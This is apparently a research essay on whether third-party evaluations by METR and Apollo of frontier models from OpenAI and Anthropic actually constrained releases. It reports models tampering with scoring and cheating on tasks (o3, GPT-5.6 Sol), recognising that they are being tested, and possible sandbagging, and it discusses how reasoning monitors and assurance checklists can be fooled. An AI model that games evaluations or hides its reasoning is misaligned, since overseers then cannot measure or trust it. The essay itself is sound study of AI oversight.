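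Alfour's word "reversal" is wrong, though, because AI companies never had the burden of proof for evaluators to remove. As one reply to his essay points out, companies in common-law countries may do what no law forbids, and that was true of AI before anyone evaluated it. American drug makers have had to prove both safety and efficacy only since 1962, after a disaster caused a public outcry. Some safety frameworks have even put a little of the burden on AI companies. Under Anthropic's, doubt alone was enough to activate the ASL-3 safeguards.

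Critics could make the more modest claim that tests made the existing default look responsible. Most critics don't report anyone actually relying on a clean result, but Akash had heard people say that companies should be allowed to deploy models as long as ARC Evals, the team that became METR, couldn't find anything wrong with them. Similarly, in Alfour's experience, people take evaluators' silence about extinction as a neutral confirmation that the situation isn't urgent.

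This is limited evidence of a legitimizing effect, because both writers are campaigning against what they describe, and neither says who was reassured or whether it affected any decision. But it is direct evidence for that part of the critics' charge, and the inference and reporting arguments provide none.

### Would the people and money have gone to lawmaking?

Alfour's other main complaint is that evaluations "crowd out effort" to pass binding rules. He thinks funders and talented people who worry about extinction go into testing because it is respectable and doesn't require them to say publicly that they want AI development stopped. Since he believes no outside evaluation has ever blocked or delayed a model, he regards most of that effort as wasted. He recommends that donors support ControlAI or similar groups instead. He discloses his connection to ControlAI, but that connection is still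 a reason to want evidence beyond his word.

There is little evidence that evaluation work crowds out campaigning. The post *What's the deal with evals* says funders "seem particularly enchanted with evals". This fits Alfour's account, but the post gives no figures. To establish crowding out, someone would have to show that the money or people that went to evaluation would otherwise have gone to campaigning, and that the campaigning would have worked.

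Both steps are doubtful. One commenter who agreed with much of Alfour's essay thought the money given to METR and Apollo Research, another evaluator, would have been better spent on Palisade, a group known for a study of models resisting shutdown. But Palisade also does research, though with a sharper message. Alfour complains that METR's chief executive used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, and that staff have moved between evaluators and AI companies. If so, many of these people would probably otherwise be building models rather than lobbying legislators.

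A commenter on *The Spectre haunting the AI Safety Community*, an earlier essay by Alfour, demanded evidence that ControlAI's campaigning works better than other approaches, and didn't consider the signatures of 35 members of Parliament on its statement good evidence. A reply pointed to briefings for more than 150 British representatives and two debates in the House of Lords. The campaign has therefore drawn a decent amount of attention, but it is still far from producing a law. Another reader of *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* complained that the essay never connects the culture of evaluators to any failure to pass regulation. Several others argued that evaluations help prepare for regulation.

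Attention may be easier to crowd out than money. One reply to Alfour describes how this could happen without a biased test or a misleading report. An evaluator truthfully tells a busy official that a certain model can't yet cause a certain catastrophe, and the official turns to something else. When the official later realizes how fast the technology was moving, the conversation will look like a disservice. The experiments on voluntary pollution programs are consistent with this.

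### The audit as a ritual

Critics of auditing in other fields have described the same pattern. In *The Audit Society* (1997), a study of how auditing spread through British institutions, the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditors often check an organization's procedures and records instead of its work. Such audits mainly produce comfort, and the organization learns to make itself easy to audit. When something goes wrong, people tend to call for more auditing instead of asking whether audits work. Writers on technology policy call it "audit washing" when a company seeks an audit for the sake of appearances.

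Part of Power's argument fits AI well. When a company commits to a written framework, reviewers can confirm that it followed every step without learning whether the steps reduce the danger. An outside review of a risk report has the same weakness. The company also decides which evaluators get access, a conflict of interest that AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* also describes in proposals to let developers choose their own auditors. As Power would have expected, people usually propose fixing weak evaluations with deeper ones.

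The tests themselves fit his account less well, because they measure the model rather than the company's procedures. Evaluators estimate a time horizon by watching a model attempt real tasks. The estimate may be inaccurate, but a company can't change it by improving its paperwork.

In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR also stated that it hadn't intended to claim to have audited anything or to be providing meaningful oversight, and that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude consisted of informal pilots. Its chief executive said much the same in an interview, adding that confidentiality agreements had left the team without formal permission to raise an alarm. Yet Akash's acquaintances were ready to accept the team's clean results as permission, which suggests that disclaimers don't stop people from taking comfort in such results.

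The analogy also doesn't show that rituals are permanent. The auditors in Gujarat became far more accurate when their incentives changed. *Evaluation as a cooperation enabling tool*, an essay on the game theory of testing, argues that evaluation is much less useful on its own than with commitments and penalties. An evaluation is most likely to become a ritual when a bad result has no consequences for the company.

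In Gujarat, the false readings went to a regulator that could close a plant, so it is clear whom they misled and what the plants gained. Akash, Alfour and Stein-Perlman don't identify anyone in a similar position for AI, such as an official who dropped or weakened a rule after reading that a model was below a threshold.

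## What did companies do after outside autonomy evaluations?

Through the end of 2025, companies released every model that METR evaluated with their cooperation, and none publicly said that it had delayed or limited a release because of METR's findings. METR also never reported a dangerous level of autonomy during that time, so no company had to decide whether to delay a launch over such a result.

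### METR's fifteen evaluations

METR lists fifteen evaluations from March 2023 to September 2026. Eight of the reports came out after the model's release, so they can't have affected it, although METR may have told the company something privately beforehand. Three of the eight covered models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR tested without the developers' involvement. Another three, on GPT-4o, the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and o1 with an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, came out roughly two to four months after the releases.

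METR's most recent evaluation, of Claude Opus 5.5, reached no conclusion about any of Anthropic's thresholds. The other eight evaluations are described below. Most of the testing times come from statements in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which miclchen gathered with an AI model's help and spot-checked.

| Model | METR's report | Model's release | Access | Conclusion | What the company did next |
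|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and Claude | March 17, 2023 (after release) | March 14, 2023 | Informal pilots, time not stated | Neither could replicate itself | Had already released both |
| o1-preview | September 12, 2024 | Same day | 6 days | No better than the best public model, but no confident upper limit | Released it three days after testing ended |
| GPT-4.5 | February 27, 2025 | Same day | 7 days, with an earlier version | OpenAI's own rating for autonomy was "low" | Released it |
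| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | April 4, 2025 (after release) | February 2025 | About a week | No dangerous autonomy, but strong on some AI research tasks | Had already released it |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 16, 2025 | Same day | 15 days, with earlier versions | Above trend, but no significant catastrophic risk | Released both |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | Same day | 3 weeks, with some of the model's reasoning | Three main threats unlikely, with some margin | Released it six days after METR's preliminary results |
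| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 19, 2025 | Same day | 2 weeks, with some of the model's reasoning | Low-risk step beyond GPT-5 | Released it five days after METR's draft |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 26, 2026 | 2026 | API access, including raw reasoning | Cheating made the measurement unreliable | Released it |

The 2023 pilots were the least formal of the outside evaluations. The team that became METR tested whether early versions of GPT-4 and Claude could acquire resources and copy themselves, and found that they could not. METR later stressed that the pilots were not audits, because it had lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation and its findings were not formally expected to inform the companies' release decisions.

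Some of the later conclusions were easy to believe. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* reported that the model scored 40 percent on a set of tasks that included acquiring resources, far below deep research, a product OpenAI already had. Claude 3.7 Sonnet looked stronger. PulseAugur's *METR finds Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows strong AI R&D capabilities*, a machine-written summary, reported that the model performed about as well as human experts on some AI research tasks when it had enough time.

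METR found o1-preview no more capable than the best public model it had tested, but could not confidently say how capable it might be with more effort to draw out its abilities. OpenAI released it anyway. This is only slight evidence that the evaluation served to legitimize the release, because models in 2024 were weak enough that a careful company might also have released it.

OpenAI reported in o3's system card that METR had measured a time horizon of about an hour and a half, above the trend METR had projected, and had caught the model cheating. In 5 of 24 attempts at a task to make a piece of code run faster, o3 tampered with the scoring, for example by changing the timer to record an implausibly short time. METR still didn't think the results showed significant catastrophic risk. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the company's own tests and determined that o3 was below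 the "High" threshold in every category. OpenAI released the model on the day METR's report came out.

### GPT-5 and the assurance checklist

METR received its first version of GPT-5 on July 10, 2025, and gave OpenAI preliminary results on August 1. METR considered three threats. The first was that GPT-5 might make AI researchers more than ten times faster, which could cause capabilities to grow out of control. The second was that it might mislead researchers about its abilities or sabotage their work. The third was that it might be capable of "rogue replication", meaning it could run independently of people and evade attempts to shut it down.

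OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 65 minutes to four and a half hours. This was in line with the trend, and METR considered it far short of what any of the three threats would require. GPT-5 failed every attempt on at least seven tasks, and METR was confident that those failures reflected real limits on its ability.

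These scores would mean little if GPT-5 had been sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. METR used a program based on o4-mini, an older model, to check GPT-5's written reasoning from 789 attempts, and the program found no clear evidence of sandbagging. People who read some of the reasoning found that GPT-5 sometimes identified the situation as a test and adjusted its approach to the kind of test. In one case it correctly identified the exact task. METR conceded that it had used no rigorous countermeasures, so a sufficiently capable model could have undermined the evaluation, but it thought that faking the results undetected was probably well beyond GPT-5.

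METR based that judgment partly on an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions it asked OpenAI to confirm. OpenAI told METR that it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning. It also said that the measured capabilities were consistent with the increase in effective training compute, and that it knew of no evidence contradicting METR's main results and no technique or internal tool that would drastically improve performance. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says these answers made the evaluators more confident that their results weren't misleading.

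METR tentatively concluded that all three threats were unlikely, and OpenAI reported that conclusion in its system card. The conclusion relied partly on what OpenAI had told METR, so readers saw some of the company's own assurances under an independent nonprofit's name. This is close to what critics mean when they say evaluations provide cover. To its credit, OpenAI also listed the assumptions and its answers in the card, so a careful reader could see how much the conclusion depended on the company's word.

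The card also included METR's objection to the timing. If METR had found a significant risk, the best time to address it would have passed before METR got access, because all three threats also apply to a model that is used internally or stolen.

### Carrying the finding forward to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR tried to address this problem in advance by extending its conclusion about GPT-5 to models that OpenAI had not yet built, as long as their development was "incremental". METR defined this as an improvement no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5, with no important change in the model's design, tools or access.

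In November 2025, METR applied that finding to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. It measured a horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes, about 18 percent longer than GPT-5's. GPT-5's horizon had been about 50 percent longer than o3's, so the new model was well within the definition. OpenAI also answered a new version of the checklist. METR said it had not independently verified the answers and was assuming they were true.

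METR dropped most of its sabotage assessment because it had struggled to decide which kinds of sabotage to cover and thought a convincing answer might require working much more closely with the developer.

METR then used past rates of improvement to project six months ahead. Allowing for OpenAI having had similar models internally 60 days before release, it calculated a worst-case horizon of 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026. It settled on 20 hours as a safer upper bound and asked whether a model at that level could carry out either of the remaining threats.

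METR did not think the model it evaluated could make researchers ten times faster or carry out rogue replication. For a tenfold speedup, the model would need to do nearly all of the researchers' engineering with very little supervision, since checking and correcting its code in detail would probably take more than a tenth of the time needed to write it by hand. Rogue replication would require the model to work reliably while police and fraud investigators tried to stop it. Some models that could solve hour-long programming problems had made catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine.

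The conclusion held under several checks. When METR counted cheating as success and removed seven faulty tasks, the horizon rose to about 5 hours and 15 minutes, with an upper confidence limit of 17.4 hours. METR considered even this far from concerning. It mainly cautioned that a breakthrough in algorithms or an unusually large increase in computing power could break the trend.

The new approach let METR raise an alarm before a dangerous model existed. But it also meant that METR had largely cleared the next model before seeing it, as long as the trend continued and OpenAI's assurances were true. The forecast also became hard to check. By May 2026, when the six months ended, METR could no longer measure reliably above 16 hours, so it could not tell whether a model had passed 20. That June, METR (2026) could not get a dependable figure for GPT-5.6 Sol at all because the model cheated so often.

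### How long did the testers get?

In April 2025, five days before OpenAI released o3, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut its safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. A tester quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less".

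METR added to the criticism when its o3 report came out, saying it had tested the model in a relatively short time with simple scaffolds and expected more effort to produce higher scores. OpenAI denied compromising on safety, according to Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, a summary of TechCrunch's coverage. When another reporter asked about the Financial Times story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated safety framework.

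METR's access doesn't show the decline the newspaper described. METR had six days with o1-preview in September 2024, seven with GPT-4.5, fifteen with o3 (METR's report said three weeks), three weeks with GPT-5 and then two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. According to a correction reproduced in All Global News' *OpenAI Partner Limited Testing Time for O3 AI Model*, METR had not meant to suggest it had less time for o3 than for o1. The comparison with GPT-4 is also uncertain, because OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before that launch but didn't say how long each had access.

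Testing time was still short by the standards evaluators and regulators were adopting. Under the European Union's July 2025 code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of the most serious risks. GPT-5 came closest, with access starting four weeks before release. Government testers often had less time. miclchen found that Britain's AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026.

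Improving the scaffold and investigating odd failures usually raise a model's score, but a week leaves little time for either, so short tests tend to produce reassuring results. Problems late in testing can leave even less time. On November 12, a week before the launch of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected the version METR was testing and that METR should ideally rerun its evaluations. METR sent OpenAI a draft report two days later.

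### A question that changed Anthropic's report

The best-documented effect of outside scrutiny in these years came from a review rather than a test. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic wrote a pilot report arguing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received an unredacted draft on August 20, sent Anthropic a checklist like the one for GPT-5, and followed up on the answers.

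One question was about Claude's written reasoning. Anthropic's case relied partly on being able to spot bad intentions there. If training rewards a model for reasoning that looks harmless, the model may learn to leave out its real motives, which makes the reasoning less useful as a warning. Anthropic first answered that it had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR later said that its questions had helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunications about its training.

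This is stronger evidence than anything in METR's model evaluations, because it shows what caused the change. Anthropic had given a wrong or at least overconfident answer, and it investigated because an outsider kept questioning it. This also shows how the assurance checklist can help when the evaluator can follow up on the answers. To check the accuracy of the company's answers, METR had asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them. By publication it had interviewed only one, and found no substantial inconsistencies.

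METR's other criticisms also had some effect. An earlier version of its review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed 3 and 9. Some issues in the final version were new, so the drop doesn't equal the number Anthropic fixed. METR still thought that Opus 4 might have misaligned motives that it never wrote down, and that Anthropic was too confident that the model's awareness of being tested hadn't distorted the results. Despite these objections, METR agreed overall that the risk was low.

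None of this held back a release, since Anthropic was already selling both models, but it may have affected later ones. METR recommended avoiding unnecessary pressure on a model's reasoning, and reported that Anthropic had suggested steps in that direction for future models. Anthropic also described publicly how it had handled such pressure in Opus 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. METR acknowledged that it had to take many of Anthropic's claims on trust, and that its methods would not work against a developer that tried to game the review.

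### Did an outside evaluation ever stop a model?

Gabriel Alfour claims that no outside evaluation has ever blocked or delayed a model, and METR's public record through 2025 is consistent with that. Outside testing has changed releases, however. Fixes followed tests by the British and American governments, though those tests were not specifically of autonomy.

The record can't show that a company would have ignored an alarming result, because METR didn't produce one, and a series of releases is weak evidence when the models really are below the threshold. The record is also incomplete, since METR's list leaves out capability tests of several other models, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and Grok 4. METR also advised OpenAI on the risk assessment for an openly released model, gpt-oss-120b, according to METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025). A list of reports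 would not include any changes that companies made privately after such work.

OpenAI has left little time between METR's evaluations and its own releases. It released o1-preview three days after METR's tests ended, GPT-5 six days after METR's preliminary results, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max five days after METR's draft. If METR had found something alarming, OpenAI would have had to call off a launch within a week. A company that expected outside results to influence its decision would probably have allowed more time for them. Part of the lateness is hard to avoid, because evaluators need something close to the final model. OpenAI did not confirm which version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was final until eight days before release.

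A case from early 2026 came closer to testing whether a company would wait for an outside assessment. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception rather than autonomy, received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24 and a second two days later. Apollo expected that developing the experiments it needed would take significant time, and decided not to give a formal assessment. Anthropic released the model on February 5 without one.

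## What happened in 2026 when tests could no longer show that a model was below a threshold?

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released without Apollo's assessment, did very well on the tests Anthropic used to show that its models could not replace a researcher. Those tests could reassure people only if the model failed them. A few months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that METR could not say how capable it was. Both companies still published below-threshold findings but had to defend them with more than test scores.

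### How a test stops being useful

Researchers call a test saturated when models do so well on it that it no longer separates one model from another. Anthropic's threshold at the time was the ability to do all of an entry-level researcher's work. No test measured that directly, so the company used shorter and tidier tasks. Passing them didn't prove that a model could do the job.

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a new model can do the job, and that models that can do it pass such a test 95 percent of the time. As long as models that can't do the job pass only 10 percent of the time, a failure lowers the tester's estimate to about 2 percent. Once those models pass 80 percent of the time, most results are passes, and a pass raises the estimate only to about 34 percent. A failure would still be informative, but failures have become rare.

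Opus 4.6 had reached roughly that point. Anthropic reported that it scored 0.613 on a set of scaled-down research projects. The set's designer had judged that a score under 0.6 would rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher. The model scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in another internal set, but solved on average only about 21 of 45 hard software repairs from a public benchmark. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a forum critique, pointed to a 427-fold speedup that the model achieved on one task with an experimental scaffold. Anthropic equated a 300-fold speedup on that task with about 40 hours of expert work.

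In the system card, Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 4.6 had "roughly reached" the scores it had set in advance, below which it could straightforwardly rule out that a model had reached the threshold. It therefore relied mainly on staff impressions of how the model handled long, complex work, and on a survey of employees. Staff had used the model heavily, under time pressure, to debug the evaluation software and analyze the results. Anthropic recognized that this could let a misaligned model interfere with its own tests. It thought the risk was small, partly because it had found no dangerous goals in Opus 4.6. The forum critique called this reasoning circular, since a model with such goals might have affected the search for them.

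Anthropic had partly prepared for this when it released the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, by promising a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. Crossing the threshold would have required a similar written case, plus ASL-3 security, which Opus 4.6 already had. Anthropic published the report on February 10, five days after releasing Opus 4.6. So it declared that the model had not crossed the threshold but did most of what the policy required if it had. A company that takes its policy seriously would do this with an unclear result, although Anthropic only had to write a report and did not have to delay the release.

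### The February 2026 risk report

Later that month Anthropic replaced its policy and published a risk report covering several dangers, including automated research, which it considered the threat most likely to transform the world. One country might gain a sudden military lead, models with dangerous goals might get new technology to help them pursue those goals, or AI progress might speed up so much that every other risk grew. Anthropic still rated the risk of such a catastrophe from its current models as "very low".

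The argument was that the risk from automated research in any field was low for the time being because Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating AI research. AI research could serve as an early warning for other fields because it is the field Anthropic understands best. With most of the tests saturated, the claim about AI research depended mainly on the survey.

Anthropic asked 16 members of its technical staff whether Opus 4.6 was more than 50 percent likely to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools. Anthropic reported that none of them thought so. The staff said the model couldn't manage a week of ambiguous work on its own and lacked the understanding of the organization needed to set priorities. But they estimated that it raised their productivity by 30 to 700 percent, with a median of 100 percent.

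Anthropic's staff also estimated how much more computing power an older model would have needed to match a newer one. They concluded that progress had been fairly steady for about a year, but they had low confidence in the estimate.

### METR accepts the conclusion but not the argument

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) found that this evidence did not establish the conclusion, mainly because the survey could show so little. The most skeptical answer respondents could give was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. If all 16 had put the chance at 40 percent, Anthropic would have got a unanimous result, even though a 40 percent chance is not very low.

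The result wasn't unanimous at first, either, as five of the 16 gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of them never answered the question directly, and Anthropic counted that person as a no. METR saw only summaries of these exchanges and had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But Anthropic followed up only on the worrying answers, so an employee who had ticked "unlikely" after misreading the question would have stayed in the count.

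The survey's wording may also have nudged people. Its title named the safety level at issue, its introduction described the answers as a main input into the decision, and its key table covered capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR also doubted that people could judge such things well, having run controlled trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity. In the best known trial, programmers overestimated how much AI had helped them. That kind of error would make a survey overstate a model's abilities, so it doesn't clearly favor Anthropic. METR worried more about asking people what a model could do at its best when they had spent little time with it.

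METR's most important objection, which would apply even to a perfect survey, is that AI could dramatically speed up research without fully automating it. For example, models might write all the code, run every experiment and analyze the results while people only chose the direction. If choosing the direction had been a tenth of the work and the rest now took almost no time, research could go up to ten times faster, given enough computing power. The survey would still have correctly found that the model couldn't replace the researchers.

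METR also wanted an explicit argument for treating AI research as an early warning for fields such as biology and cybersecurity. It thought this assumption was probably right but did not investigate it. Overall, METR found significant problems in the reasoning behind three of the report's five main claims.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low. In its summary of the original review, METR (2026) explained that it would probably have disagreed if Anthropic's report had been its only evidence. It agreed because of its own evaluations and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated research in an important field. An earlier METR review, of the sabotage report, had relied on similar evidence. METR (2026) wrote in March that it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

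Months of uneventful public use are good evidence, but Anthropic couldn't have had that evidence when it decided to release the model. METR began its official review on March 6, a month after the release, and sent Anthropic the final versions on April 27, when the model had been on sale for almost 12 weeks. METR concluded that Anthropic had been right but hadn't shown it. Relying on public use as evidence for a truly dangerous model would mean waiting to see whether a catastrophe happened.

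METR expected Anthropic to revise the risk report to make clear that a respondent had never directly answered the key question, and to describe the assumed improvements in scaffolding as "modest", as the survey had. These changes removed one significant and one minor issue from METR's list, but didn't address the 50 percent cutoff or the possibility of fast progress without full automation. For future surveys, METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an answer option for a chance below 1 percent.

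The cover hypothesis predicts that a company will correct only its wording after an outside objection, as happened here. But this is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because METR agreed with the conclusion and its review didn't call for withdrawing the model. Mowshowitz reached a similar judgment in February in *Claude Opus 4.6*. He thought the release was correct, but that Anthropic's process was breaking down and wasn't on track to get the answer right reliably for Opus 5.

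### Three measurements of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR had difficulty evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol because the model often cheated on the tasks. It sometimes exploited flaws in the testing environment or used forbidden shortcuts to learn what the scoring program checked for. METR detected more cheating than it had for any other public model tested with the same scaffold. It calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

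| How METR counted the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

A made-up example shows how much the scoring rule can matter. Suppose a model honestly completes 24 of 30 attempts at one-hour tasks. In 30 attempts at 16-hour tasks, it succeeds honestly in ten, cheats in ten and fails in ten. If the tester counts cheating as failure, the success rate on the long tasks is one third, and METR's method gives a horizon of about 6 hours. If the tester leaves out the attempts that involved cheating, the rate is one half and the horizon is 16 hours. If the tester counts them as successes, the rate is two thirds. The fitted success rate then stays above one half across the range of task lengths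 tested, and extrapolating beyond that range gives a horizon of 256 hours.

The usual rule of counting cheats as failures is sensible for ranking models, since a model that cheats hasn't done the task. It is less suitable for showing that a model is below a threshold, which requires an upper limit on what the model can do. A model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly, so 11.3 hours may be too low. Counting cheats as successes gives no better upper limit, because the resulting figure is far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

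METR based its judgment on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. These suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models at software and research tasks. METR therefore did not believe that the model would enable fully automated AI research, or that it met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR gave no verdict on the lower "High" threshold in its report, which OpenAI had to approve before publication.

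The threshold that mattered for the release was the lower one, High. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines High for self-improvement as roughly the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, and Critical as roughly full automation of AI research. A model can be far from automating research and still be as useful as such an assistant, so METR's conclusion did little to support a finding of "below High".

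METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and shared the model's cheating, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse misbehavior. But METR added that it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to hide it. It wrote that testing a model before release can't settle the question, because an evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

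### OpenAI's grounds for "below High"

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) stated that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reached High for AI self-improvement. OpenAI published the card on July 9, after a limited preview it had begun at the U.S. government's request. OpenAI had just replaced some of its tests, including one that models were saturating and another with problems that turned out to be unsolvable under the test conditions.

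The new set included 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research that had taken experienced researchers hours to days to fix. GPT-5.6 Sol did meaningfully better than GPT-5.5 but solved only some of the difficult bugs. It was strong at writing fast code for OpenAI's own hardware. In a test of improving existing small models, it beat GPT-5.5 but tended to rely on a few strategies. A revised set of 72 machine-learning competition problems was already closer to saturation than the original, although OpenAI considered it more informative.

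In the last test, models had to speed up the training of a small language model on a single chip, and GPT-5.6 Sol did substantially better than GPT-5.5. OpenAI cautioned that the task was small and so didn't demonstrate an ability to design and run training at the largest scale. That is true, but it is a limit of the test and not evidence that the model would fail at a larger task.

The unsolved bugs are much better evidence, because debugging is a large part of research and the model had a fair chance to show it could debug. But in discussing the five tests, OpenAI doesn't give a score that would have counted as High. Stein-Perlman made the same complaint about o3 a year earlier. The finding may well have been right, but readers had to trust OpenAI's judgment about how to weigh the results together.

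OpenAI summarized METR's report in the card. It disclosed that METR didn't consider the time horizon robust and that METR thought the model wouldn't enable fully automated AI research. It linked to the three estimates but didn't include them. OpenAI suggested that the cheating might come from better instruction following and from training the model to be persistent. The UK AI Security Institute found a less alarming pattern on its cybersecurity tests, where GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12 percent of samples, compared with 15 percent for GPT-5.5. METR pointed out that the wording of the task and the scaffold can affect how often a model cheats.

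OpenAI treated a similar doubt differently in cybersecurity. When it tested a later model, it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. It made no such statement about High self-improvement capability in GPT-5.6 Sol, even though the measurement of that model's autonomy was unreliable. OpenAI's other evidence may have been strong enough to rule out High, but the card doesn't show that.

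According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's November system card identified GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model the company had released externally at the High level. Mowshowitz gave OpenAI credit for admitting this, but did not expect the accompanying monitoring and alignment checks to be enough when it mattered most. The declaration came about four months after the GPT-5.6 card. OpenAI was therefore willing to make such a finding, at least when it didn't have to withhold the model.

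### How the thresholds changed

Anthropic and OpenAI both rewrote their autonomy thresholds during these years.

| Date | Company | Old threshold | New threshold | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | Early signs of self-replication, defined as 50 percent success on a list of tasks | Automating an entry-level researcher's work or dramatically speeding up AI scaling | The policy needed more flexibility |
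| March 2025 | Anthropic | Both research abilities under one heading | A separate threshold for each | To clarify which abilities required safeguards beyond ASL-3 |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | "Model autonomy", which included surviving and replicating without help | "AI self-improvement", with self-replication moved to a list of topics for research | To focus on severe harms that met five criteria |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Automating an entry-level researcher's work | Compressing two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one | The old thresholds were too ambiguous, and rivals were not holding back |
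| April 2026 | Anthropic | The same, but open to two readings | Doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of researchers | Readers had found the wording unclear |

Self-replication, the subject of METR's first tests, stopped being a separate threshold at both companies. Anthropic had called its original tasks placeholders, and in October 2024 it admitted that it had already changed them without updating its policy, though the policy could be read as requiring an update. It thought the new tests better measured whether a model could do work that takes an expert two to eight hours. The ability to do such work became a checkpoint for further assessment and no longer triggered stronger safeguards by itself.

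The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that, under criteria adopted in 2025, OpenAI would track a danger with thresholds only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. Measurability is a reasonable requirement for a threshold, but it means that a company can drop a serious danger from its list because nobody has yet found a good way to test for it.

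Anthropic said that its April 2026 change didn't significantly alter the policy, but the new wording excluded the reading of the threshold under which its own staff's survey answers would have been most inconvenient. In the February survey, the median employee thought Opus 4.6 had doubled their productivity, so if the threshold had meant doubling researchers' productivity, the model might already have reached it. Anthropic had a good reason to prefer the other reading, under which progress itself must double. Progress also depends on computing power, so researchers who work twice as fast don't necessarily produce twice the progress, and people are poor judges of their own speed.

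Companies can also change what a threshold requires. In May 2025, the month it first activated the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the security standard to exclude more kinds of insider attack. That standard was one of the two requirements for a model that crossed the entry-level research threshold.

The revisions became more frequent as models improved. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four versions from September 2023 to May 2025 and five more from February to July 2026.

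### Moving goalposts or fixing bad ones?

*Claude Opus 4.6* makes the case against the companies: if a model aces every test for an ability, the company should either presume the model has it or admit that better tests were needed. Anthropic had chosen the 0.6 cutoff itself, but when Opus 4.6 crossed it, Anthropic decided that the result wasn't conclusive. Nineteen days after releasing the model, Anthropic also replaced the threshold.

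The usual defense of raising the thresholds is that the early ones were badly drawn, and for the test scores this is largely correct. The 0.6 line depended on one designer's judgment. METR, which had no commercial interest in the answer, agreed that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research even though the model had crossed that line. People who set thresholds in 2023 and 2024 had never seen a model that was excellent at short, tidy tasks and poor at a week of ambiguous work. They tended to choose tests that were too easy, so most honest corrections would also have made the thresholds harder to reach. The increase alone therefore doesn't show that the companies acted in bad faith.

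The reply is less convincing for the February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy. A summary, *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*, quotes the company's explanation that capability thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than expected. But the new threshold isn't obviously easier to check. An outsider could conceivably test whether a model does a junior researcher's job, but an evaluator needs years of a company's private records to tell whether its AI progress has doubled and whether AI caused the change.

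Ambiguity also doesn't explain why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards weren't ready. It could have rewritten the threshold and kept that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports an executive's explanation that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". That may be a good argument against pausing alone, but it has nothing to do with how well defined the thresholds were. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

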